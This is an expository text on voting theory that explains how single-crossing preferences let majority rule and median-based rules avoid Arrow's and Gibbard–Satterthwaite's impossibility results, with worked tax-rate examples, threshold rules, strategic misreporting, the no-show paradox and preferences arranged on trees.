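Suppose there are five voters, and society ranks y above z if at least 4 of them do, x above z if at least 3 do, and x above y if at least 2 do. These thresholds decrease down the table, so the theorem guarantees an admissible result, as we can also check directly.

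| Votes | Society's ranking |
|---|---|
| At least 4 voters prefer y to z | xyz |
| Fewer than 4 prefer y to z, but at least 3 prefer x to z | xzy |
| Fewer than 3 prefer x to z, but at least 2 prefer x to y | zxy |
| Fewer than 2 prefer x to y | zyx |

In the first row, the four voters who prefer y to z all have the ranking xyz, so x also has enough votes against both y and z. The other rows follow in the same way.

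This rule puts y at a disadvantage. It needs four votes to beat z. It also needs four to beat x, because x needs only two to beat y. A simple majority decides between x and z. In the tax example, the group would adopt the middle rate over either of the others only if at least four of the five voters preferred it.

Unlike majority rule, this rule can produce a ranking that no voter holds. If three voters rank the alternatives xyz and two rank them zyx, x beats both y and z with three votes. But y needs four votes to beat z and gets only three, so z ranks above y and society's ranking is xzy.

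Now suppose that y needs 2 votes to beat z, x needs 4 to beat z, and x needs 2 to beat y. Two voters hold xyz and three hold zyx. The two xyz voters are enough to put y above z and x above y, but not x above z, so z beats x and society's preferences form a cycle. Under these thresholds, two voters can put y above z and two others can put z above x, although no admissible ranking contains both preferences.

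With five voters there are 125 ways to choose the three thresholds, and in 35 of them the thresholds never rise as you go down the table. Each of the other 90 produces a cycle in some profile. If y needs fewer votes to beat z than x does, a cycle occurs when just enough voters for y to beat z hold xyz and the rest hold zxy. Society then ranks y above z and z above x, but it also ranks x above y because everyone does. If x needs fewer votes to beat z than to beat y, a cycle occurs when just enough voters for x to beat z hold xzy and the rest hold zyx. Society then ranks y above x and x above z, but it also ranks z above y because everyone does.

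### Why the theorem holds

Puppe and Slinko first prove that any two of society's preferences are compatible. Suppose society ranks a above b and c above d, but no admissible ranking contains both. Everyone who prefers a to b must then prefer d to c. Since the winning coalitions are order-preserving, the group that made society rank a above b would also make it rank d above c, which is a contradiction.

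We still need to find one admissible ranking that contains all of society's preferences. In a single-crossing sequence, the rankings that contain a given preference form an unbroken block starting at one end. Among the blocks for society's preferences, the shortest from the left end and the shortest from the right end overlap, because any two of society's preferences are compatible. Any ranking in the overlap also belongs to all the other blocks. If all the blocks start at the same end, the ranking at that end belongs to all of them.

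To see that there are no other rules, suppose every admissible ranking with a above b also has c above d, but some group can make society rank a above b and cannot make it rank c above d. Let the group's members hold a ranking with a above b, and let everyone else hold one with d above c. Society must then rank a above b and d above c, but no admissible ranking does both.

### Treating voters and alternatives alike

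If all three preferences need the same number of votes, k, society adopts the ranking of the k-th voter in the line, counted from the xyz end. This is because the supporters of "y above z", "x above z" and "x above y" each form a block at that end, and a block contains at least k voters exactly when it contains voter k. With five voters, k = 3 gives majority rule, while k = 2 gives the second voter's ranking, which in the tax example is the second-poorest voter's.

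The rule with k = 2 treats voters alike but not alternatives, since x needs two votes to beat z while z needs four to beat x. To treat alternatives alike, a rule must require the same number of votes for any alternative to beat any other. With n voters, that number is (n + 1)/2, a simple majority, so n must be odd. Majority rule is therefore the only rule in the family that treats both voters and alternatives alike. Nehring and Puppe found the same result for a much wider class of voting problems.

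It matters that this demand applies to every pair, because the thresholds 4, 3 and 2 put only y at a disadvantage. They already treat x and z alike, since exchanging those two letters in every ballot exchanges them in the result.

If we don't require equal treatment of voters, the family also includes dictatorships and rules close to them. For example, society could rank x against z as Ann does, put y above z only if Ann and Bob both do, and put x above y if either of them does. This rule is order-preserving and has no dictator, but Ann alone decides one pair and nobody besides Ann and Bob has any influence. Avoiding a dictator is therefore a weak requirement, and majority rule goes well beyond it by giving every voter the same power on every pair.

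### Dasgupta and Maskin on the robustness of majority rule

A designer who doesn't know which rankings to expect might want a voting rule that works well on as many domains as possible. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) proved in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule does this. They count a rule as working well on a domain if it meets five conditions there. It must respect unanimity, treat voters alike, treat alternatives alike, and pick a single winner except when the votes split in one of a few exact proportions, such as half and half. The fifth condition, a version of independence due to John Nash, requires that a winner remain the winner when other alternatives drop out.

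They prove that if any rule works well on a domain, majority rule does too. They also prove that if another rule ever disagrees with majority rule on a domain where majority rule works well, leaving aside exact ties and similar special splits, then majority rule works well on some domain where the other rule doesn't.

To prove the first part, suppose majority rule fails on a domain. The domain must then contain Condorcet's rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy, for some three alternatives. Suppose some other rule works well there, the voters form many equal groups, and a single group loses when it disagrees with all the others about a pair. Let group 1 hold xyz, group 2 hold yzx and the rest hold zxy. Then x can't win, because only group 1 prefers it to z, and y can't win, because only group 2 prefers it to x. So z wins, and by independence it would still win if x dropped out. Since groups 1 and 2 both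 prefer y to z, two groups also lose to the rest when they disagree with them about a pair.

Moving another group from zxy to yzx shows that three groups lose too, and repeating this step shows that all the groups but one lose to a single group. This contradicts the assumption that a single group loses. If we assume instead that a single group always wins, then two groups must also win against the rest, then three, until all but one win against a single group, which contradicts the new assumption.

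Dasgupta and Maskin's proof of the second part uses the same four rankings as the tax example. Suppose a rule lets two voters out of five beat the other three, and that two voters hold zyx, one holds zxy and two hold xzy. Then y beats x and x beats z with two votes each, while z beats y unanimously. The rule has no winner, whereas majority rule picks z.

Other common rules work on fewer domains than majority rule does. Under a points system, each triple must contain an alternative that every voter puts in the same place among the three, so at most two of the six rankings can occur. Our four-ranking domain is therefore too large. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives xzy and two rank them zyx. With two points for first place and one for second, z beats x by 7 points to 6. Without y, x beats z by three votes to two.

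Plurality rule, which elects whoever has the most first places, works well only if each triple contains an alternative that nobody ranks first among the three. The tax example meets this condition because nobody puts y first. The other single-crossing sequence, xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx, doesn't. If three voters hold xyz, two hold yzx and two hold zyx, x has the most first places, but y would beat x by four votes to three if z were removed.

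The result depends on requiring equal treatment. In a constitution, for instance, people may want the existing text to have an advantage. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (1998), Dasgupta and Maskin dropped equal treatment of alternatives, kept Arrow's form of independence and added a mild condition on ties. The most robust rule is then unanimity rule with an order of precedence, under which the alternative that comes earlier in a fixed order wins unless everyone prefers the other. In another early version of the work, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (1998), they weakened equal treatment of voters instead and found that weighted majority rules are then as robust as simple majority rule.

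The 2008 theorem compares rules across domains, so it doesn't exclude other rules on a particular domain. In the tax example, plurality rule also works well. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, showed that if voters must also be unable to gain by misreporting their preferences, majority rule is the only possible rule on any domain where some rule meets all the conditions.

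### Where dictatorship returns

Restricting the domain doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's conclusion. His argument shows that a voter who is decisive over one pair is also decisive over others, using profiles in which, for example, that voter ranks the alternatives xyz and everyone else ranks them yzx.

This step is impossible in the tax example because yzx isn't admissible. There, a group that can put y above z can also put x above z, and a group that can put x above z can also put x above y, but the converses can fail. Under the thresholds 4, 3 and 2, for example, two voters can put x above y against the other three, but they can't put x above z or y above z. On a free triple, where all six rankings are admissible, a group that can decide one pair must be able to decide every pair.

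No monotone Arrovian aggregator for two or more voters can treat them all alike on a free triple. The preferences x above y, y above z and z above x are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent. Nehring and Puppe (2010) show that if three groups of voters can each secure a different one of these preferences, the groups must have a member in common. Otherwise, each voter would be missing from at least one group and could hold a ranking that contains the other two groups' preferences. All three preferences could then win, which would make the result inconsistent.

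If there are n voters and only the number on each side matters, the three thresholds must therefore add up to at least 2n + 1. The same is true of the reverse cycle, so the six thresholds must add up to at least 4n + 2. But the two thresholds for each pair add up to n + 1, so the six add up to 3n + 3, which is less than 4n + 2 whenever n is 2 or more.

One free triple produces a dictator only over its own three pairs, as Blau's example with a fourth alternative at the top or bottom shows. In Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem, a chain of overlapping free triples makes one voter the dictator over every pair. Two free triples that share a pair must have the same dictator, since only one voter can decide that pair. Barberà and colleagues call a domain with such a chain saturating.

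A single-crossing domain cannot contain a free triple. Its rankings remain single-crossing when restricted to three alternatives, and a single-crossing sequence contains at most four of the six rankings that a free triple requires. It therefore cannot contain a chain of free triples either. But the absence of free triples doesn't guarantee that majority rule works. A domain that lacks only yzx has no free triple, yet three voters with rankings zyx, xzy and yxz still produce a majority cycle.

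Many restricted domains still allow enough variety in preferences for Arrow's conditions to imply a dictator. Barberà and colleagues report that Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton extended the dictatorship theorem in 1989 to economies where people care only about their own consumption of several goods. Small changes to such domains can make other rules possible, but most of these rules are unattractive because they let some voters dictate part of the ranking.

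Single-peakedness also may not help if the alternatives don't lie on a line. Nehring and Puppe's 2010 paper considers preferences that are single-peaked on a network of alternatives. If the network stays connected whichever alternative one removes, as a ring does, every monotone Arrovian aggregator is dictatorial. Only a line allows a rule under which no voter dictates the ranking of any pair.

### The objection that a constitution must cover every case

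One may object that this avoids Arrow's theorem instead of answering it. People choose a constitution before they know what preferences voters will have, and it may stay in force for generations. Its voting rule must still work when some voters have the ranking yzx. Arrow was looking for a complete method of making decisions, and majority rule isn't one if it works only when preferences fit a pattern.

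Dasgupta and Maskin reply that it is "too pessimistic" to require a rule to meet every condition for all possible preferences, because some preferences are very unlikely. In the 2000 US presidential election, Al Gore stood to the left of George W. Bush, with Ralph Nader further left than Gore and Pat Buchanan further right than Bush. Someone who favoured Gore might have ranked either Nader or Bush second, but would have been very unlikely to prefer Buchanan to Bush. In France in 2002, polls suggested that nearly all voters ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. If every voter does so, preferences need not be single-crossing, but they satisfy Sen's value restriction, so majority rule still avoids cycles.

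The theorems require all voters, not just nearly all, to have admissible rankings, but a few exceptions need not matter. If the other voters decide every pair by a margin of more than three votes, three voters with yzx can't change any result. This argument is less convincing for close votes, and for new issues where nobody yet knows how voters will usually disagree.

The objection is also stronger against a fixed list of rankings than against single-crossing itself. In the tax example, the list depends on the transfers. If the transfer at a rate of 0.3 were 14 instead of 8, people with middle incomes would like that rate best, and the admissible rankings would be xyz, yxz, yzx and zyx. A designer who relied on the original list would have excluded the wrong rankings. But every profile would still be single-crossing with voters ordered by income, and the majority ranking would still match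 the ranking of the voter with the median income.

We should therefore distinguish two domains. In the first, each voter may hold any ranking from a fixed single-crossing set. The second contains every profile that is single-crossing in some order of the voters. With three voters and three alternatives, the first domain has 64 profiles and the second has 204 of the 216 strict profiles. The other 12 are exactly those that produce cycles. The second domain excludes no individual ranking, but whether it allows one voter's ranking depends on the others'. If Ann holds xyz and Bob holds yzx, Carl may hold anything except zxy. If Ann and Bob both hold xyz, Carl may hold zxy too.

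Majority rule also meets Arrow's other conditions on the larger set, because the representative voter theorem applies to each profile separately. Most of the alternatives to majority rule no longer meet them. Any profile with only two different rankings is single-crossing, so Arrow's step from one pair to another works again. Suppose k votes are enough for x to beat y. Let k voters hold xyz and the rest hold yzx. Society puts x above y and, by unanimity, y above z, so k votes are also enough for x to beat z.

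Similar profiles show that k votes are then enough for y to beat z, and for y to beat x. The same number of votes is therefore enough in both directions, so k must be a simple majority. Among monotone rules that treat voters alike and meet Arrow's remaining conditions, only majority rule works for every single-crossing profile, even without requiring equal treatment of alternatives. The step from pair to pair doesn't lead to a dictator here, because the contradiction that rules out majority rule on a free triple requires three rankings that form a cycle.

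A constitution can also include a fallback, such as counting points, for when the voters' rankings contain a Condorcet cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a rule that follows majority rule in all other cases works well on every domain where majority rule does. By Arrow's theorem, no fallback can satisfy all the conditions for every profile, and counting points violates independence. But the violation would be confined to profiles that contain a Condorcet cycle, so it would never occur when voters' preferences are single-crossing.

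## Voters who may misreport their preferences

So far we have treated every ballot as the voter's true ranking. But rankings are private, and a voter who can guess how others will vote may do better by reporting a false one. In the previous section's points example, three voters ranked the alternatives xzy and two ranked them zyx, and z beat x by 7 points to 6. If one of the three reports xyz instead, z loses a point and ties with x. If alphabetical order breaks ties, that voter's first choice, x, now wins.

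A social choice function, which picks one alternative for each profile, is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may have any ranking and a rule has at least three possible outcomes, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks the outcome one particular voter likes best.

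One way to remove the incentive to misreport is to allow only two outcomes. In a majority vote between x and z, a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less. But *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) points out that such a rule is inefficient on an unrestricted domain, because the group can't choose a third alternative y even if everybody likes it best. The other way is to restrict the domain of preferences.

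### Why choosing the median favourite is safe

Suppose the alternatives have a known order from left to right, and an odd number of voters with single-crossing preferences choose the median of their reported favourites. If everyone is honest, the winner is the median voter's favourite, which is also the Condorcet winner. Saporiti and Tohmé prove that no voter can gain by lying.

Let m be the median favourite, and suppose Ann's favourite lies to the left of it. If she names another alternative at or to the left of m, the median doesn't move. If she names one to the right of m, the median either stays at m or moves right, say to b. She can't prefer b to m, because m is another voter's favourite and lies between her favourite and b. As we saw with top monotonicity, single-crossing voters always prefer such an alternative to the one beyond it. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies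 to voters whose favourites lie to the right of m, and a voter whose favourite is m has nothing to gain.

Groups can't gain by misreporting either. Suppose every member of a group prefers some b to the right of m to the outcome m. By the argument about Ann, their favourites all lie to the right of m. More than half of all voters have favourites at or to the left of m, so these voters are all outside the group. Their ballots alone keep the median from moving right, whatever the group's members report.

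With single-peaked preferences, Ann has a different reason to report truthfully. She likes alternatives less the further they lie beyond m. With single-crossing preferences, she might prefer a distant alternative to a nearer one, and the proof for that case works only because m is somebody's favourite.

### Adding fixed ballots

The median rule belongs to a larger family of rules. Before the vote, the group can add fixed ballots, each naming an alternative, and then choose the median of the fixed ballots and the voters' favourites combined. With n voters and n − 1 fixed ballots, the total is odd, so there is always a single median.

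With three voters there are two fixed ballots. If one is at each end of the line, they cancel out and the median of the voters' favourites wins. If both are at the left end, the leftmost of the voters' favourites wins, and if both are at the right end, the rightmost does.

Fixed ballots elsewhere can let a voter gain by misreporting. Saporiti gives an example with the four rankings of the tax example, xyz, xzy, zxy and zyx, and fixed ballots at y and z. Suppose the voters have the rankings xyz, xzy and zyx. The five ballots, from left to right, are x, x, y, z and z, so y wins. If the second voter, who likes y least, reports zyx, the ballots become x, y, z, z and z, and z wins. In the tax example, a person with an income of 30 who votes like the richest person gets a tax rate of 0 instead of 0.3, and consumes 30 instead of 29.

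The same fixed ballots can also produce an outcome that every voter ranks last. If two voters have the ranking xzy and one has zxy, the five ballots are again x, x, y, z and z, and the outcome is y when everyone votes honestly.

Both problems come from the fixed ballot at y, which no admissible ranking puts first. Saporiti calls a rule of this kind a "peak rule" if every fixed ballot names an alternative that some admissible ranking puts first. Under a peak rule, no individual or group can gain by misreporting. The argument is the same as for the median, because the winner is always the favourite in some admissible ranking, even if no actual voter holds that ranking.

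When preferences are single-peaked, no voter can gain by misreporting, wherever the fixed ballots are placed. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1980, and also proved that no other rule is strategy-proof, treats voters alike and chooses an alternative whenever it is everyone's favourite. Weymark (2011), in *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, including finite sets like those used here. The table compares the two single-crossing sequences on x, y and z. The one on the right contains all the single-peaked rankings.

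| Fixed ballots | Winner if the voters' favourites are x, x and z | Safe for xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx? | Safe for xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | x | yes | yes |
| x and y | x | no | yes |
| x and z | x | yes | yes |
| y and y | y | no | yes |
| y and z | y | no | yes |
| z and z | z | yes | yes |

### Why there are no other safe rules

Saporiti's main theorem is about a maximal single-crossing domain, one to which we can't add a ranking without violating single-crossing. On such a domain, the peak rules are exactly the rules that are strategy-proof, anonymous and unanimous. An anonymous rule treats voters alike, and a unanimous rule picks an alternative if it is everyone's favourite.

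The theorem needs all three conditions. Always choosing x is strategy-proof and anonymous but not unanimous, while always choosing Ann's favourite is strategy-proof and unanimous but not anonymous. The rule with fixed ballots at y and z is anonymous and unanimous but not strategy-proof.

The hardest part of the proof is to show that a safe rule can depend only on the voters' favourites. Suppose the tax example has two voters, Ann and Bob, and that for some report by Bob, the outcome depends on whether Ann reports xyz or xzy. Those rankings differ only over y and z, so the outcome must be y when she reports xyz and z when she reports xzy. Otherwise she would gain from a false report in at least one case.

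Bob's reported favourite can't be x, because then x would win unanimously. He can't be reporting zxy either, because someone with that ranking, facing xyz, would rather name x as their favourite and get x instead of y. So he must be reporting zyx.

Now suppose Bob reports zxy instead. As just shown, Ann's choice between xyz and xzy then makes no difference. If the outcome is z, then when Ann reports xyz and Bob's true preference is zyx, he gains by reporting zxy, because he gets z instead of y. If the outcome isn't z, then when Ann reports xzy and Bob's true preference is zxy, he gains by reporting zyx, because he gets z. Either way, the rule isn't strategy-proof. By symmetry, a strategy-proof rule can't distinguish between zxy and zyx either. Saporiti proves the two-voter case for every maximal domain and then extends it to more voters.

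The next step shows where the fixed ballots come from. With everyone else's reports held constant, l is the outcome if Ann reports the leftmost ranking, xyz, and r is the outcome if she reports the rightmost, zyx. The outcome l can't lie to the right of r, or Ann would gain by reporting zyx when her true ranking is xyz. Saporiti shows that the outcome is always the median of Ann's favourite, l and r. She gets her favourite if it lies between l and r, and otherwise whichever of the two is closer to it.

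With two voters, let f be the outcome when one reports xyz and the other zyx. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who reports which. Applying the last step to Bob shows that l is the leftmost of f and Bob's favourite, and r is the rightmost. The outcome is therefore the median of Ann's favourite, Bob's favourite and f, so f is the fixed ballot. With n voters, there are n − 1 fixed ballots. The kth is the outcome when k voters report the rightmost ranking and the rest report the leftmost.

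In the tax example, f can't be y. If it were, the rankings xzy and zyx would lead to y, and the first voter would gain by reporting zyx.

The domain has to be maximal because a smaller one may leave out voters who would gain by lying. Suppose two voters can have only the rankings xyz and zyx, and the rule picks y whenever they disagree. Nobody puts y first, so this isn't a peak rule. But it is strategy-proof, since a voter who lies when they disagree only makes the other voter's favourite win. A voter with the ranking xzy would gain by lying, but the domain doesn't include that ranking.

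By the theorem, a safe rule that meets the other two conditions never chooses an alternative that no admissible ranking puts first. Preferences over the remaining alternatives are single-peaked, so the dips that single-crossing allows do not occur among them. In the tax example, such a rule never chooses the middle rate. Excluding these alternatives does not reduce efficiency, because Saporiti also shows that voters never all prefer another alternative to a peak rule's winner.

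Fewer rules are safe from misreporting if voters' rankings may form any single-crossing profile instead of coming from one fixed list. A fixed ballot at y might then be harmless in one profile but let a voter gain by misreporting in another where nobody puts y first. According to Saporiti and Tohmé, only fixed ballots at the two ends of the line remain safe. The remaining rules choose the leftmost favourite, the second from the left, and so on, including the median.

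### Ballots outside the domain

A voter in the tax example might submit the ranking yxz, which isn't on the list of admissible rankings. The group could reject the ballot, but Saporiti objects that people in a free society may rank the alternatives however they like. A designer would also need to know a lot about the voters to write the list. Single-peakedness raises the same difficulty, because whether a ranking is admissible depends on how the alternatives are ordered.

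Saporiti shows that the group doesn't need to reject ballots with inadmissible rankings. Suppose it still takes the median of the reported favourites and fixed ballots, whatever rankings people submit. If all the true rankings are admissible and everyone else submits an admissible one, a voter can't gain by misreporting, even with an inadmissible ranking. The proof that peak rules are safe from misreporting uses the fact that the honest outcome is the favourite in some admissible ranking, and it holds whichever false ranking the voter submits.

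Honesty may not be a voter's best strategy if other people's ballots are inadmissible. Saporiti and Tohmé consider voters 1, 2 and 3, with rankings xyz, xzy and zyx, and a ballot that asks only for a favourite. Suppose voter 1 names y and voter 3 names z. If voter 2 honestly names x, the median is y, voter 2's last choice. If voter 2 names z instead, z wins, which voter 2 prefers. Voter 1 has no good reason to name y if voter 2 is honest, since voter 1's favourite, x, would otherwise win, but voter 2 can't rule out a mistake.

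Their solution is to vote on people instead of alternatives. The group elects one of its members by pairwise majority votes, and that person then chooses the alternative. The winner will choose their own favourite, so the election is in effect a choice among the members' favourites. No one can bring y into the contest unless it is some member's favourite. Preferences over the remaining alternatives are single-peaked, so each voter's best strategy is to honestly support the candidate whose favourite they like best.

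### When nobody has fixed the order in advance

To find the median favourite, a group must know the order of the alternatives. Tax rates and other numbers have a natural order, but candidates may not. If the group instead tries to work out the order from the ballots, or just looks for a Condorcet winner, voters can hide the pattern in their preferences by misreporting them to create a cycle.

Suppose a committee of three chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also needs a rule for the ballots xyz, yzx and zxy, which form Condorcet's cycle. Whichever option that rule picks, some member will sometimes have a reason to create the cycle by misreporting their preferences.

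| Choice in a cycle | True rankings | Honest winner | False ballot that creates the cycle | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | xzy, yzx, zxy | z | voter 1 reports xyz | x |
| y | xyz, yxz, zxy | x | voter 2 reports yzx | y |
| z | xyz, yzx, zyx | y | voter 3 reports zxy | z |

In each row the liar gets their favourite. The true rankings are always single-peaked, which makes them single-crossing too because there are only three alternatives. But the order that makes them single-peaked differs from row to row, with z in the middle in the first row, x in the second and y in the third. If the committee had agreed on the order x, y, z before the vote in the last row, voter 3's lie would have been useless, because the median of x, y and z is y.

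Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, prove that other procedures have the same problem when preferences are single-peaked on some line but nobody specifies the line in advance. Any procedure in which no group can gain by misreporting together must then be dictatorial, and without a dictator, honesty can't always be every voter's best strategy regardless of what the others do. They conclude that most real lawmaking systems give people reasons to be insincere even when the issue is one-dimensional and some alternative is unbeaten.

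The theorem is about single-peaked preferences, but the committee example shows that single-crossing alone doesn't prevent a voter from gaining by misreporting. The example doesn't show how often such gains are possible. To create a cycle, voter 3 has to know quite a lot about the other two ballots, and a mistake could leave voter 3 with a worse outcome.

### Taking account of how strongly people care

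Even when everyone votes honestly, the median does not depend on how strongly they feel. If 51 people slightly prefer x to y and 49 people would be badly hurt by x, majority rule picks x. Someone who wants to maximize the voters' total welfare would choose y.

Averaging what people ask for, instead of taking the median, rewards exaggeration. Suppose three members want budgets of 2, 3 and 7 million. The average is 4 million, but the member who wants 3 million can ask for 0 and bring the average down to exactly 3 million. Francis Galton made a similar point in 1907, when he recommended the median estimate because an average gives cranks more influence the more extreme their estimates are.

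In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016) look for the rule that gives the highest expected welfare among strategy-proof rules, which leave voters no reason to lie. Without payments, no strategy-proof rule can treat two people with the same ranking differently just because one cares more. But the designer can use general knowledge of how strongly people on each side tend to feel to set a different vote threshold for each alternative.

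One procedure puts the alternatives to the vote one at a time, from left to right, and adopts the first that gets enough votes. The number required must never rise from one alternative to the next, and the last alternative needs only one vote. An honest voter votes no until their favourite comes up, and yes from then on. Voting yes earlier could only change the outcome to an alternative left of the favourite when waiting would have led to something closer, and voting no for longer could only move the outcome further right. So if the others also switch from no to yes at most once, honesty is a best strategy, and nobody regrets it even after learning everyone else's preferences.

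These hurdles are equivalent to fixed ballots. An alternative needs n − k votes, where k is the number of fixed ballots at or to the left of it. With three voters and fixed ballots at y and z, x needs three votes, y needs two and z needs one. If the voters' favourites are x, x and z, then x fails with two votes and y passes with the same two. The median of x, x, y, z and z is also y.

The model assumes that every alternative is somebody's favourite, so preferences are single-peaked as well as single-crossing. It therefore doesn't cover the tax example, but it still leaves many rules to choose from. When the German parliament voted in 1991 on where to put the capital, 658 members faced four alternatives, which allows 47,698,420 different rules of this kind.

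Flexible hurdles can produce a higher total payoff than majority rule. Suppose people have the rankings xyz, yxz, yzx or zyx, and each gains 1 from their first choice, gets nothing from their second and loses 10 from their third. If two voters have the ranking xyz and one has zyx, majority rule picks x, for a total of 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. If x needs a unanimous vote and y then needs only one vote, the group chooses y, which is everyone's second choice, for a total of 0.

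To find the best hurdles, Gershkov and colleagues describe each voter by a type, such as income, and assume that the types are independent draws from a known distribution. In their simplest case, the gain from moving to the next alternative on the right rises in a straight line with the voter's type. Let c be the type that is indifferent between the two. If A is the average type below c and B is the average type above it, the left-hand alternative should need a share of the vote equal to

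(B − c)/(B − A).

For example, suppose types are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the cut-off c is 0.3. Then A is 0.15 and B is 0.65, so the required share is 0.35/0.5, or 70 percent. People below the cut-off have less at stake because they are on average only 0.15 away from it, while those above are 0.35 away. When exactly 70 percent vote for the left-hand alternative, the two sides' expected gains balance, since 0.7 × 0.15 equals 0.3 × 0.35. If the next cut-off is 0.6, the required share there is 40 percent. The required share falls from left to right for many common distributions, including the normal.

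In a large electorate, a single fixed threshold is nearly as good, as long as voters' types are independent. The share of votes required for the left-hand alternative should equal the share of people whose type is below the mean. For decisions that depend on income, this share is more than half because mean income is above the median. Gershkov and colleagues estimate it at between 58 and 68 percent in Western democracies, although their formula gives about 70 percent at the highest level of inequality they consider.

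This result depends heavily on how one measures welfare. It assumes that people's stakes rise in proportion to their income and that a unit of benefit counts equally whoever receives it. Together, these assumptions give rich voters' preferences more weight. Someone who thinks an extra dollar matters more to the poor would set a different hurdle.

The gain over simple majority rule may also be modest. In a model of spending on a public good, Gershkov and colleagues find that majority rule achieves a fraction q(2 − q) of the greatest possible welfare, where q is the ratio of the median type to the mean. This fraction is 96 percent when the median is 20 percent below the mean, and 75 percent when the median is half the mean.

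Some governments make larger changes harder to pass. Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation by a simple majority, but larger increases of up to 5 percent need three-quarters of the votes, and anything beyond that needs a referendum.

### Gaining by staying at home

A voter can also try to change the result by not voting. The no-show paradox occurs when a group of voters gets a winner its members prefer by staying home instead of voting honestly. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) proves that this can't happen when preferences are single-crossing and the rule always picks an unbeaten alternative.

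Suppose *a* wins, and everyone in some group prefers *b* to *a*. Since *a* is unbeaten, at least as many people prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. If the group abstains, *b* loses supporters and *a* loses none, so *a* strictly beats *b*. The remaining profile is still single-crossing and so has an unbeaten alternative, but it isn't *b*.

The single transferable vote, also called instant-runoff voting when there is only one winner, doesn't have this protection. It repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers each of its votes to the next remaining alternative on that ballot. Suppose 15 people vote as follows, in a single-crossing order.

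| Ranking | Voters | Voters if two stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| xyz | 6 | 6 |
| yxz | 2 | 2 |
| yzx | 2 | 2 |
| zyx | 5 | 3 |

If everyone votes, y has only four first places and is eliminated, and x beats z by eight votes to seven. If two of the voters with the ranking zyx stay at home, z is eliminated instead. Its three remaining votes go to y, which beats x by seven to six. The two absentees prefer y to x, so abstaining gives them a better result. It also elects the Condorcet winner, since y beats x by nine votes to six in the full electorate.

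Mohsin generated random elections and checked by computer whether any group could gain by abstaining. The table gives the results for 100 voters and ten alternatives.

| How the preferences arise | Elections in which some group could gain |
|---|---|
| Voters and alternatives at points on a line | 97.9% |
| Single-peaked, every alternative equally likely to be a voter's favourite | 97% |
| Single-peaked, every single-peaked ranking equally likely | 45% |
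| Single-crossing | 20.3% |

The paradox is less common with fewer alternatives. With three, it occurred in about 32 percent of the elections on a line and in none of the single-crossing elections, but the 15-voter example shows that it can happen in a single-crossing election with three alternatives.

The large differences between the rows show how much the percentages depend on the way the rankings are generated. To produce single-crossing elections, Mohsin built a random sequence of rankings and then drew voters evenly from it. In many such sequences, one alternative comes first in more than half of the rankings. That alternative is likely to win outright, and people who prefer something else only increase its share of the vote by staying at home. Real voters aren't spread evenly over a random sequence, so these percentages don't measure how often the paradox occurs in actual elections.

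The figures also include any group that could gain, even if its members could not have known this or coordinated. Mohsin therefore tested whether people could gain from knowing only the alternatives' positions. With five alternatives, a to e, evenly spaced on a line, three voters with the ranking bacde got a better winner by abstaining in 14.1 percent of elections and a worse one in 1.2 percent. For three voters with the ranking cbdae, who are closer to the centre, abstaining helped in 2 percent and hurt in 16.6 percent.

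## Voters arranged on a tree or network instead of a line

Suppose a town lies where three roads meet, with a village at the end of each road, and a regional committee must rank four projects, a, b, c and d. The town's residents rank them abcd. The villages' rankings are acbd, abdc and bacd, each of which differs from the town's on one pair. Puppe and Slinko use these four rankings, without the town and villages, as an example of preferences that are single-crossing on a tree but not on a line.

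The committee has one member from each village and nobody from the town.

| Vote | Member 1 (acbd) | Member 2 (abdc) | Member 3 (bacd) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | a | b | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | c | b | b | b wins 2–1 |
| c against d | c | d | c | c wins 2–1 |

All three members also prefer a to c, a to d and b to d. The majority relation is therefore abcd, the town's ranking, which no member holds. Each member is outvoted by the other two on one pair, so none is decisive. As in Condorcet's profile, this means each member would have to be at an end of a single-crossing line, which is impossible because a line has only two ends.

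This time there is no cycle. Black's theorem guarantees that, since all four rankings are single-peaked on the line c, a, b, d. The road map gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on single-peakedness and also shows why the decisive voter is missing.

### Single-crossing on a tree

A ranking is between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The rankings acbd and abdc both put a first and b above d. The town's ranking, abcd, does too, so it is between them. It is also between the rankings of any other pair of villages.

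A tree is a network of places and links with exactly one route between any two places. A set of rankings is single-crossing on a tree if one can give each ranking its own place so that every ranking on the route between two others is also between them in the sense just defined. On a line, which is a tree without branches, this is ordinary single-crossing.

If voters on a tree disagree about a pair of alternatives, the ranking of that pair switches on exactly one link, and cutting that link separates the two groups of supporters. In the example, b and c switch on the road to the first village, c and d on the road to the second, and a and b on the road to the third.

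This makes it easy to find the majority's ranking when the number of voters is odd. The search can start at any place on the tree. If one of the branches that begin there holds more than half of the voters, the search moves one step into that branch and repeats the check. It never turns back, because fewer than half of the voters are behind it, so it must eventually stop. The ranking where it stops is the majority's, because everyone who disagrees with it about a given pair lies beyond the link where the pair switches. Those voters are therefore all in a single branch, which holds fewer than half of the voters.

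On a line, the walk always stops at a place where somebody lives. If the place were empty, all the voters would be in at most two branches, and one branch would hold more than half the voters, so the walk would continue. At a junction, three branches can each hold fewer than half the voters, so the walk can stop at an empty place. In the example, nobody is decisive when the town has no voters and no village has more than half of them. This happens in 6 of the 64 possible profiles with three voters and in 90 of the 1,024 with five.

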